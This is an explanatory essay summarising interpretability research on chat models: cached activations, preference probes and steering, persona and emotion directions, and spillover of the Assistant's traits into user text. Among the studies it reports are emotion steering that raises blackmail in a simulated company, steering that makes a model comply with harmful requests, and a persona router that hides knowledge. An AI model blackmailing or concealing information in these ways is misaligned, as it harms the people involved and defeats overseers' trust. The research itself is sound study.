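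Normally the text fixes the activations, so a model that consults its earlier predictions behaves just like one that recomputes them. The method separates these two possibilities by changing the activations while keeping the text the same, though this puts the model in a state that may not arise in normal use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also stresses that models' access to their own internal states is unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

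G. and Lindsey edited the key-value cache in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They paired open requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, with specific ones, such as one to describe haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, the model usually reported the prefill. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the positions of the open request with those from the haggis request.

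This swap almost eliminated detection. Before it, the probability of the model reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight subject areas, the reverse swap made the model deny that answers it had generated without a prefill were its own, for at least one timing of the swap. The swap could work even after the answer was complete and could no longer be changed.

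G. and Lindsey interpret the overwritten entries as the model's stored intent, which would mean that the model prepares the Assistant's topic during the user's turn. A simpler explanation is that keys and values from a request about haggis also record that the user asked about haggis, and an answer that begins "Haggis is" fits that request whether or not the model had intended anything. The experiment establishes that the verdict depends on the cache. The injection of "bread" is better evidence of a stored intention because it did not replace the user's request with another one.

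The cache can also hold traces of the probabilities behind a token. A transcript shows that David said "Honestly" but not how likely the model had rated that word. G. and Lindsey found internal representations of how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own prediction. Steering these representations toward greater surprise made the model's next predictions less certain. They think this partly explains why each of five chat models made more certain predictions when reading its own replies than when reading those of the other four. A typed copy of the same reply would produce the same activations, so such a model responds to how well the words fit its predictions, regardless of who entered them.

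Both experiments concern the Assistant. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that it is still unclear how far models tie such states to the Assistant in particular, rather than to the user or other people in the text. Prakash and colleagues found pointers that suggest a model can keep separate records of what two fictional characters believe. No comparable experiment here has separated David's intentions from Linda's.

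### Where the cache ends

All these effects stay within one context. A new conversation starts with an empty cache, apart from any opening it shares with stored text.

Prefix caching lets a server reuse keys and values across conversations that start with the same tokens. Suppose a company puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every conversation. One customer then asks for the story of Linda and David, and another asks about a refund. The server can compute the keys and values for the instructions once and use them in both conversations, but it has to compute the rest separately for each.

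David appears only after the instructions, so nothing he says can change their entries, even if his conversation created them. Reusing the entries may make a reply start sooner, so a customer might infer from the timing that someone had recently sent the same opening. That would leak information between customers, but it would add nothing to the model's computation. A faulty server that supplied the wrong entries would be an exception, with much the same effect as pasting in part of another customer's conversation.

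Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently. Attention still operates separately within each request, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Chodavarapu and Xu cite earlier work in which changes in batch size, the number of processors or the type of hardware altered a model's output through rounding. If "Honestly" and "It" are almost equally likely as the next token, another customer's request could change which one is chosen, and David might confess instead of evading.

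Separate prompts are therefore not fully independent, because the output also depends on the order of the arithmetic. But only a rounding error crosses between them, and it depends on how the server groups the work. The error contains no keys, values or words from the other conversation. To send a message this way, David would need some control over the server's workload, and the receiving model would need a way to read tiny errors as a signal.

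Some model designs could let one customer's conversation affect how another's is processed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If a server limits how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, one customer's tokens can displace another's, depending partly on what the first customer's text contains. The displaced tokens would be processed differently, but they still could not attend to anything said by a character in the first customer's conversation.

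## What different characters share inside the network

Two conversations with no text or cached activations in common still run on the same weights. If a model writes David in one and an honest manager in the other, it might use a separate part of the network for each character, or the same parts in different states. A change to a shared part could affect both characters, while a change to a part used only for David would not affect the manager's lines.

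Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest in *Where is the Mind?* that characters largely use the same circuits, with a few directions reserved for what differs between them, because a network of fixed size can represent more that way. All characters need grammar, arithmetic and some idea of what others know. That they share circuits is only a hypothesis, and it could be true of arithmetic but not of motives, so researchers have to test each kind of circuit separately.

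### Reading a direction and pushing along it

The residual vector at a token position is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many of the features researchers find in models seem to be directions in this space. If a model has a feature for cheese, the point lies further along the cheese direction when the text is about cheese.

A linear probe is a formula that estimates some quantity from the residual vector x:

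μ̂ = w · x + b

The researcher collects many vectors for which they already know the quantity, and a program chooses w and b to make the estimates as accurate as possible. The list of numbers w is a direction in the space. The researcher can apply the probe to text by a character whose text was not used to train it. If the estimates are still accurate, the model represents the quantity in a similar way for both characters. But a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, as happened in the experiments on rhyme.

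Activation steering tests whether a direction can affect behaviour. While the model is running, the researcher adds a vector v to the residual stream:

h ← h + c · v

Here c sets the strength and sign of the push. The vector may come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from those on another. A good experiment also tests a random vector of the same length, since any large enough push will disturb the model. Even with this control, steering shows the effect a direction can have, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

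### One probe and seven characters

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used both methods to find out whether characters share representations of their preferences. They studied Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

They began by measuring preferences. They showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete, drawing on 6,000 tasks that included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, using a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In its simplest form,

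P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being the model's choice, and a gap of 1 raises the chance for the better one to 84%.

Next, they had the model read each task by itself and trained a probe to estimate the task's utility from the residual vector at the end of the user's turn. They didn't tell the model to play a character, so the preferences were the Assistant's. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the measured utilities at r = 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics the probe had not been trained on.

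If the Assistant likes mathematics problems, for example, a probe could predict its choices just by recognizing that a task is mathematical. Gilg and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. When they added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", the change in the probe's score on tasks about that subject correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence said the person liked or disliked something. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50.

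The main experiment, on Gemma, added six characters. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for a larger set and picked characters whose preferences differed: a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They took new measurements of each character's utilities, then applied the Assistant's probe to the model's activations while it played that character.

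If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its estimates for Kross should match his preferences no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The Assistant's utilities correlated with Kross's at −0.146, so he tends slightly to dislike what the Assistant likes. The probe's estimates correlated with his utilities at +0.243. In all 42 pairings of one character for training and another for testing, the probe's estimates matched the test character's utilities better than the training character's own utilities did.

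A correlation of 0.243 is weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. The change of sign and the consistency across all 42 combinations are better evidence of sharing than the accuracy for any one character.

Another test paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer fulfilling each request. On average, the probe scored the harmful version 4.52 points lower than the harmless one with the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with Kross. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of the conversation, did not show this reversal. In Qwen, the evil prompt shrank the gap but did not reverse it.

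The direction therefore seems to represent how much the *current* character favours something, much as "here" refers to a different place depending on who says it. Characters can share such a representation and still want opposite things. If the direction works the same way in stories, David's wish for the senior post and Linda's would both have positive values along it, but neither character would take on the other's wish.

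### Steering their choices

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. From the strongest push against a task to the strongest push towards it, the Assistant's probability of choosing that task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99, and the average for the six other characters rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. The strongest push was only 6% of the typical length of the residual vector, and random directions of the same size had no effect on the Assistant's choices.

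Kross chose the harmless task when the researchers steered in favour of it, which suggests that the direction doesn't only represent obedience to the instructions that describe the character. If it did, steering should have made him choose the harmful task more often, whichever task the researchers favoured.

Steering also affected characters differently in open conversation. Steering in the positive direction raised Kross's average evilness rating, as judged by another model, from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, though somewhat stronger steering made it comply with 65% of harmful requests that it had always refused before.

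### How far the preference result goes

Gilg and colleagues conclude that some preference information transfers across the six characters they prompted. But each probe remained biased towards the character it was trained on. When they trained a probe on one character and tested it on another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first character's preferences and only 0.43 with the second's. Characters evidently do not all represent preferences in exactly the same way.

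The direction is also one of several that carry preference information. Pushing along it can control Gemma's choice, but Gemma can evidently choose without it. When the researchers removed it from the residual stream, the model still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of cases.

Steering had little effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted preferences slightly better there than in Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, a push of 5% of the residual vector's typical length shifted choices by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger pushes shifted them by no more than 0.17. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which may respond differently to a push at a single layer. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that a small model may have to represent several characters' preferences in a shared space, while a larger one has the capacity to keep them separate. If so, the argument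 from limited capacity would weaken as models grow.

The results for characters created by further training are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary chat model predicted the preferences of all eleven retrained characters better than the baseline did. But when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's.

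Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference attractor, meaning a set of preferences that probes lean towards whichever characters they are trained and tested on. Such an attractor might appear if a language model were a single alien agent that wears each character as a mask, as some people picture it. They call this agent a shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The lean that remained after accounting for the characters used in training and testing resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and several others' about as much. The test compared this lean only with the seven characters' preferences, however, so it could miss an agent whose preferences resembled none of theirs.

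### Traits, roles and emotions

Beckmann and Butlin describe 2025 work in which Chen and colleagues looked for common directions behind personality in two small chat models. Chen's team prompted the models to show a trait, then to suppress it, and took the difference between the activations. They found seven of these "persona vectors", including ones for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

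Marks and colleagues cite two findings as evidence that the vectors behind the Assistant's traits, such as sycophancy, are not peculiar to the Assistant. Chen and colleagues broke the vector for evil down into narrower features, such as psychological manipulation and insults, which also respond to examples of those things in pre-training text. In earlier work on a Claude model, features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were strongly active on passages where humans showed those traits, and injecting them gave the Assistant the same traits. Similar features appear when narrow training changes a model's character more broadly. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of shared features.

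Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole roles instead of single traits in *The Assistant Axis*. They told three chat models to play 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and hives, and to answer 240 questions as each. They asked each question under five versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each character.

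They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation had ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants. The roles' positions along this direction were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

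Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average vector minus the average role vector, then steered models along it. When they told Qwen 3 32B to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. Steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

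The best evidence of sharing comes from base models, which have had no training as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led the models to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to have inherited a direction that already distinguished some kinds of human character from others.

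The axis leaves out much about a character. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. The role directions also accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues averaged over many answers, which brings out stable differences between roles but hides what the model computes at a particular word. Their results indicate that roles differ along common dimensions, but don't identify the circuits that determine where a character falls along them.

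Emotions link fictional people to the Assistant more directly. Gilg and colleagues explain that Sofroniew and colleagues obtained their 171 emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing activations from stories the model wrote about different emotions. Sofroniew's team then tested the directions on the Assistant, including in a simulated company where it could commit blackmail. According to Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) attributes the rise to the "desperate" direction alone. It also reports that emotion vectors can change the behaviour of much smaller models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

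Goldenberg and Gross would call these directions abstract representations of emotional concepts rather than functional emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions, but they think the directions in Claude only change what the model writes, as any other feature of the context does. This reading fits well with the idea that different characters share parts of the network. To write a desperate man in a story, the model needs a concept of desperation, and it can apply the same concept to the Assistant.

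### Evidence for separate parts

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, argue that characters have specialized parts of the network. Their method removes connections and leaves the remaining weights as they are. For each persona p, they ran the model on examples of that persona and scored the connection from input j to output i as

S_ij = |w_ij| · A_j

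where w_ij is the weight of the connection and A_j is the average activity of its input on those examples. They kept the highest-scoring connections into each output and set the others to zero. The list of connections to keep is called a mask.

The masked models expressed the personas better than the prompted models did. On a test of power-seeking, for instance, Llama-2-13B scored 41% with a prompt, about 52% with a mask, and 64% with further training.

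A mask that brings out a persona may consist almost entirely of connections that other personas also depend on. Ye and colleagues compared masks for opposite personality types, such as introverts and extroverts, and found that they differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average. Part of this overlap comes from the method, because the size of a weight counts towards its score for every persona. They also tried a version that assigns connections to one of two opposed personas, which improved most results on their tests of power-seeking and similar traits. But that version creates some of the separation itself, so it can't show how separate the personas were beforehand.

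These figures support less separation than the word "subnetwork" implies. Still, 1% of a 13-billion-parameter model is roughly 100 million connections, enough to hold a good deal that is specific to one type of character. Removing connections can also have side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Ye and colleagues remove up to 60% of the connections in each layer, which could harm general abilities in ways that coarse tests miss.

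Together, the masks and the steering experiments suggest that all characters share most of the network, though some parts matter more for some characters than for others. None of these studies has isolated a complete circuit for a character like David and measured how much of it other characters use.

### More features than dimensions

The shared parts described so far have a similar function for each character. Unrelated features can also overlap, because a model seems to need more features than it has dimensions.

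A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model can fit in many more if it uses directions that are only *nearly* at right angles. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions, the typical size of the overlap follows from a short calculation. Choose the coordinates so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore

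1/√d = 1/√4,096 = 1/64

or about 0.016. Much larger overlaps are rare. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε, in either sense, is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). For an overlap of 0.1 this comes to less than 3 in a billion. One could pick 20,000 directions at random in this space, nearly five times the number of dimensions, and probably find no pair that overlapped by more than 0.1.

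The cost is interference, or cross-talk. Suppose that part of the model reads a feature with direction u, while other features with directions vᵢ are active at strengths aᵢ. The reading is

u · h = a_u + Σᵢ aᵢ (u · vᵢ)

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the error. One unrelated feature at strength 1 typically shifts the reading by 1/64. A hundred of them shift it by about 10/64, or 0.16, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Superposition works when only a few features are active at once, which keeps the sum small. Training also tends to separate features that interfere often enough to increase the prediction error.

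Now suppose that the model represents David's rivalry with Linda along one direction and whether an invoice is overdue along another, with an overlap of +1/64. In a text that involves both, the rivalry will make the invoice look very slightly more overdue, whether that would help David, harm him or make no difference. If the overlap were −1/64, the invoice would look very slightly less overdue. The error repeats whenever the same features are active, but it is noise with respect to David's goal.

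Cross-talk would amount to a plan only if its sign depended on David's interests. A fixed angle between two directions can't make the sign do this; it would take the additional mechanisms that goal-directed influence requires. If nothing in a prompt activates the rivalry feature, the feature's strength is zero and it contributes no error.

Some overlaps in a trained model are not accidental. Beckmann and Butlin note that persona vectors are not at right angles and shift together during further training. In Gemma, whose residual vector has 5,376 numbers, the average overlap between the seven characters' preference probes was 0.09, which is small but more than six times the typical overlap between random directions. Gilg and colleagues warn that a low overlap between probes doesn't prove that they detect different features, since different weights can pick up the same information. The angles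 between traits may also reflect what the model has learned about people. If cruelty and contempt often occur together in the training text, a model can predict better by treating one as evidence of the other. Such an overlap could make David, and anyone else the model represents as a schemer, contemptuous as well.

When two features overlap inside a network, it can be hard to tell whether the overlap is accidental or learned. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that a Qwen model steered with emotion vectors sometimes produced Chinese words, and a Gemma model produced emojis. The emotion vectors may have overlapped by chance with features for language or style. But emojis and emotions also go together in ordinary writing, so the model may have learned that link.

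### Common cause and influence

Let C be a circuit that the model uses to work out what a person is hiding. Let D be David's reply to Linda, and let M be a reference from the honest manager in a separate conversation. If the model uses C for both, the causal relations are

D ← C → M

In the usual notation for causal claims, do(X) means that someone sets X from outside. P(M | do(C)) can vary with the setting of C, but there is no arrow from D to M, so

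P(M | do(D)) = P(M)

D and M might still be correlated across many models, because a model with a more suspicious version of C might write both a more evasive David and a cooler reference. The difference in C would then explain both changes, and David would not have made the reference cooler.

In the experiments on preferences, Gilg and colleagues could move the choices of the Assistant, Kross and the others with a single vector because they changed something that the model uses for all of them. They added the vector themselves, separately for each character. Kross's choices had no effect on the mathematician's, and a character cannot add a vector to the residual stream in another character's conversation.

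Two characters in the same context can influence each other through the text and the cached activations, in addition to anything they share in the weights.

One character's traits could still appear in another's text because the two share parts of the network. The preference direction seems to follow whichever character is current, but a model may not always track whose preferences apply. Post-training adjusts the weights mainly to improve the Assistant's turns, but it could also change parts that the model uses for the user's turns or for plain documents. This may have happened in the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which a chat model's liking for a task affected its predictions of the user's words.

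## When the Assistant's traits appear in text that is not the Assistant's

To test for spillover, a researcher can cut off a conversation partway through a user's message, have the chat model finish the message, and check whether the text it writes for the user shows the Assistant's traits.

### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their example, a user says a coin toss will decide between two tasks. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program to calculate how much poison would do the most harm in a city's water supply. The user announces the toss, and the text stops at the words "it came up".

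The next word is part of the user's turn and should report the result of a coin flip. The model wrote "heads", which selected the dice problem, 88% of the time, and "tails", which selected the poison program, 1% of the time. Anthropic had already measured this model's preferences between tasks and found that the dice problem was among its favourites and the poison program among its least favourite.

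A result from one prompt could reflect a habit of writing "heads", so Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones. They wrote two prompts for each pair, swapping which task was assigned to heads, for a total of 50. A model that wrote "heads" 90% of the time regardless of the tasks would give the preferred task 90% in half of the prompts and 10% in the other half, for an average of 50%. Sonnet 4.5 gave its preferred tasks substantially more than 50%, while its base model typically stayed around 50%.

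The bias toward the harmless task must have come from post-training, even though post-training works mainly on the Assistant's turns, because the base model did not show it. Writers arrange coin tosses to suit their plots, so in human writing such a coin might usually land on the harmless task. If that were the source of the bias, a model trained only to predict human writing would show it too.

It is less clear what the model was leaning towards, because the disliked task in the example is also a request for help with mass murder. A model trained to keep away from such material might avoid "tails" without otherwise ranking one task above the other.

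The chat format in these prompts also implies that the Assistant, which hasn't spoken yet, will speak next and have to do whichever task the coin selects. This result counts as spillover because the Assistant's preferences show in another speaker's words, but it doesn't cover the harder case of a prompt in which the Assistant has no part.

### Documents outside any chat

Marks and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a plain document, with no user or Assistant, headed as instructions for making anthrax. The first step was filled in and the second was blank. The model always changed the subject immediately and never wrote another step. They report that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turns.

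This comes closer to an effect on a prompt where the character never appears. But avoiding one kind of content is a narrow trait, and it may not depend on the Assistant's character. Post-training could have made some continuations very improbable in all text, regardless of who is speaking.

In the experience of Marks and colleagues, post-trained models usually continue plain text much as base models do, and show no more sign of having their own goals. For example, when they typed "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 closed the quotation mark and produced several lines of settings for a Python notebook instead of a poem, apparently because the request looked like text stored in such a file.

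The Assistant can disappear even from its own turn. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a long stretch of code, as if the conversation were part of a script. Marks and colleagues also cite earlier work in which users asked a chat model to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and it eventually began producing text that resembled its pre-training data. These cases are evidence against the view that the Assistant's traits colour everything the model writes, because the traits should at least have appeared in the Assistant's own replies.

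The Assistant's traits therefore seem to spill over strongly into text that relates to serious harm or to what the Assistant will have to do next, but they are hard to see in ordinary documents.

### Letting open models speak for the user

In 2026 a writer on the possible minds of AI systems tried similar tests on two open models, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The writer calls the Assistant *privileged* if a model treats it differently from other personas, and *dominant* if it also spreads into the rest of what the model does. Dominance could take several forms:

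- **Overgeneralization:** the Assistant's traits turn up in unrelated text. For instance, a model continuing a lost scene of *The Godfather* might have the gangsters disavow violence.
- **Resource monopolization:** the model writes other characters convincingly, but much of its internal activity goes into preparing the Assistant's next reply.
- **Agentic spillover:** the Assistant's aims and commitments influence what the model writes for someone else. If the Assistant had promised to do something and could not do it in its own turn, the model might have the user do it.
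- **Vestigial regression:** the model loses the ability to write other characters well, and their text becomes simple, repetitive or incoherent.

Qwen could still write in a user's voice. When given the start of a question in broken English about installing a Python tool, it continued in similar English, though the writer thought the continuation was a little closer to the Assistant's style. In another test, the user's message began as a plan to build a bomb. Qwen continued with harmful text much more readily than it does in the Assistant's turn, but it had the user explain that he was "just curious about the theory".

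Qwen is a reasoning model, so it writes out its reasoning in a marked-off passage before the Assistant answers. These passages are full of phrases such as "Okay, so I need to" and "Hmm". The clearest sign of overgeneralization was that the same phrases appeared in the user's messages, which had no reasoning passage and where few people would write them.

Gemma could hardly write as a user. After "I have a problem. I" it repeated "own" endlessly, which the writer compared to vestigial regression. After "I have a problem." it began offering help as the Assistant without first ending the user's turn.

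These were informal trials with a few prompts and no counts, so they can't show how common these effects are. But they make it doubtful that spillover takes the same form in every chat model. The users Qwen simulated kept their own voice and picked up a few of the Assistant's habits, while Gemma's became incoherent or turned into the Assistant.

Much of this may result from how developers train models. During post-training, they usually train the model only on its predictions of the Assistant's tokens, so nothing corrects it if its predictions of the user get worse. For example, Gemma may not have been trained to end a user's turn since pre-training, which could explain why it starts writing the Assistant's reply.

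### Activity during the user's turn

Resource monopolization would not necessarily show in the text, so testing for it requires a look at the activations. Researchers at Anthropic compared a post-trained model with its base model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns a residual vector h from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words:

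lens(h) = softmax(W · LN(J h))

W and LN have the same role here as at the end of an ordinary forward pass. The new matrix, J, records how a small change to the vector at one layer changes the final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The words at the top of the list are those that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

In one example, the user mentions taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one, and says that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the post-trained model's top words included "safe" for the lower dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

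The researchers also wrote nine prompts in which the user mentions a bereavement while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a dead relative's letters. They checked how highly each model ranked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". Both models ranked these words at the top while writing the reply, and both replies expressed sympathy. The post-trained model also tended to rank them at or near the top while still reading the user's message, and the base model did so less.

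The researchers suggest that a post-trained model can use the user's positions for the Assistant's thoughts because it no longer has to predict the user's next word. The gradient that Wu and colleagues derived supports this. If post-training counts only the Assistant's errors, a position i in the user's turn loses the term for its own prediction, and what remains is

Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over positions j in the Assistant's later turns.

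Training then rewards computation at the user's words only if it helps with the reply. This would lead to resource monopolization even if nothing in the model aimed to serve the Assistant's interests.

Activity of this kind is weaker evidence of reach than the coin flip. The lens picks up words that the model may produce much later, and the later words in a chat are mostly the Assistant's. A vector that ranks "dangerous" highly during the user's turn may not affect the model's prediction of the user's next words. Detecting the dose early is also useful for a model that will soon have to give advice about an overdose.

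The researchers told the model to play 40 roles, including a cynic, a demon, a parent and a poet. They also used 12 long conversations in which the Assistant had drifted away from its usual character. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in both settings at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, but not when the model was playing Claude as usual, and not in the base model. If the same happens when a chat model writes David, the model may represent him as a departure from the Assistant just before he speaks.

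Such a representation need not change what he says. In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options on which people reasonably disagree, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens straight afterwards, yet the model argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. When they made it begin with a factual error or an obviously wrong statement of someone else's preference, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. The Assistant's preferences were active inside the network but had almost no effect on the words, whereas in the coin-flip experiment they seem to have changed another speaker's words.

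### Four views of where the tilt comes from

Marks and colleagues discuss a range of views about whether a chat model contains any agency beyond its personas, and how three of these views would explain the coin flip and the anthrax document.

On the shoggoth view, post-training has given the agent behind the Assistant's mask preferences that mirror the Assistant's, and the agent acts on them whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues accept that agency can arise without personas. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with no human games to imitate, so their goals cannot have come from human characters. But a chat model can already write many kinds of agent before post-training begins, and adapting one of them is probably easier than building a new one, just as evolution reshaped one set of forelimb bones into arms,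 wings and flippers. Marks and colleagues expect this argument to weaken if developers do much more post-training, or train models on tasks that no human-like character could plausibly perform.

On the operating-system view, as in janus's comparison with the laws of physics, only the characters have aims. A defender can explain the coin flip by saying that post-training has strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, or in all its characters, which Marks and colleagues call persona leakage. On this account, the user reports "heads" because he has acquired some of the Assistant's dislike of poison. The view also allows simple additions such as a content filter, which would explain the anthrax document without any leakage.

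The narrative view attributes the effect to the story. A model that continues a conversation may also be predicting what kind of story it belongs to, and post-training may have taught it that events in these stories tend to go the way the Assistant prefers. This can happen without any character wanting the coin to land heads, just as a novelist can make it rain at a wedding without any character wanting rain. The story could equally go against the Assistant, for example if the model expected a helpful machine to slowly become corrupt.

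The router view lies between the shoggoth and operating system views. On this view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects which persona the model writes. For example, if a developer trained a model to keep users engaged, the mechanism might estimate how bored the user is and switch personas when boredom gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas cared about it.

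Marks and colleagues also give an example involving deception, in which a model has two personas. Alice's knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob's stops in 2020. The developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the system conceals information it has, but neither persona lies, because Bob is the one answering and he truthfully denies knowing about them.

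A router's goals would be easier to anticipate than a shoggoth's because the mechanism is crude and its goals follow closely from what the developer rewarded, though it may fail on unfamiliar prompts. It also has no style of its own, so every passage still reads like some persona. Marks and colleagues do not apply this view to the coin flip. Applied there, it would mean that the mechanism either selects a user who reports the safer outcome or wrongly selects the Assistant for the user's turn, as may have happened in Gemma.

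They do not think their observations do much to decide between these views. The base-like text outside chats counts against a strong shoggoth, which should show some consistent purpose there too. The coin flip and the anthrax document count against the idea that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. Other research also counts against that idea, since some internal features appear only after post-training (less than 1% of the features in one study). Many of these relate to refusals, false statements or the chat format.

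### Experiments that could separate them

A good start would be to repeat the coin flip with harmless tasks only. Let μ_H and μ_T be the model's measured utilities for the tasks assigned to heads and tails. One could then fit

log [P(heads) / P(tails)] = α + β(μ_H − μ_T)

Here α captures any habit of writing one side of the coin more often, and β measures the tilt towards tasks the Assistant prefers. In the published example the left-hand side is log 88, or about 4.5, while in the base model it should be near zero on average. If β stayed clearly above zero with harmless tasks, the model would be favouring what the Assistant likes. If β fell to zero, an aversion to harmful content would be enough to explain the result, leaving less spillover to account for.

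If the tilt remained, three further changes to the experiment would help. The predictions below are extrapolations from the four views, each loose enough that its defenders could adjust it.

| View | A plain story, with no Assistant, in which a coin decides a stranger's task | A character with opposite tastes in the Assistant's place | Removing Assistant-like activity from the user's words only |
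|---|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | Tilt remains | Tilt still follows the trained preferences | Tilt may remain |
| Operating system, with leakage | Tilt remains, along with other Assistant traits | Tilt still follows the trained preferences | Tilt disappears |
| Narrative | Tilt disappears | Tilt reverses if events favour whoever will answer | Tilt remains, because it doesn't depend on the user's character |
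| Router | Tilt appears only where the text resembles post-training | Depends on which persona the mechanism selects | Tilt disappears if the mechanism had selected the Assistant |

The plain story would be the best test of the narrative view. Suppose a coin in a short story decides whether a clerk spends the afternoon filing or proofreading. The Assistant isn't a character in this story, so if the coin still landed more often on the job the Assistant prefers, the bias would have to come from something other than a plot that turns out in the Assistant's favour.

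To test the change of character, a researcher could tell the model that Damien Kross, the cruel character whose preferences Gilg and colleagues measured, is the one answering, and then sample the user's coin flip. If the result reversed, that would mean the preferences of whoever is about to answer affect the user's words. This would fit Gilg and colleagues' finding that one direction can represent the current character's preferences. It would also be evidence that a character introduced only in a prompt can influence someone else's turn, at least within the same conversation.

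Leakage is harder to distinguish from a shoggoth, because the shoggoth's supposed preferences are the same as the Assistant's. A researcher could use steering to remove Assistant-like activity at the user's tokens and see whether the tilt disappears along with the Assistant's tone. If the user then wrote like an ordinary person but the coin flip was still tilted towards the dice problem, leakage would be a poor explanation. But a shoggoth might represent its preferences along the same directions, in which case steering would remove those too. Stronger evidence for a shoggoth would be a preference that the Assistant does not share and that appears consistently across many kinds of text. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a preference in Gemma.

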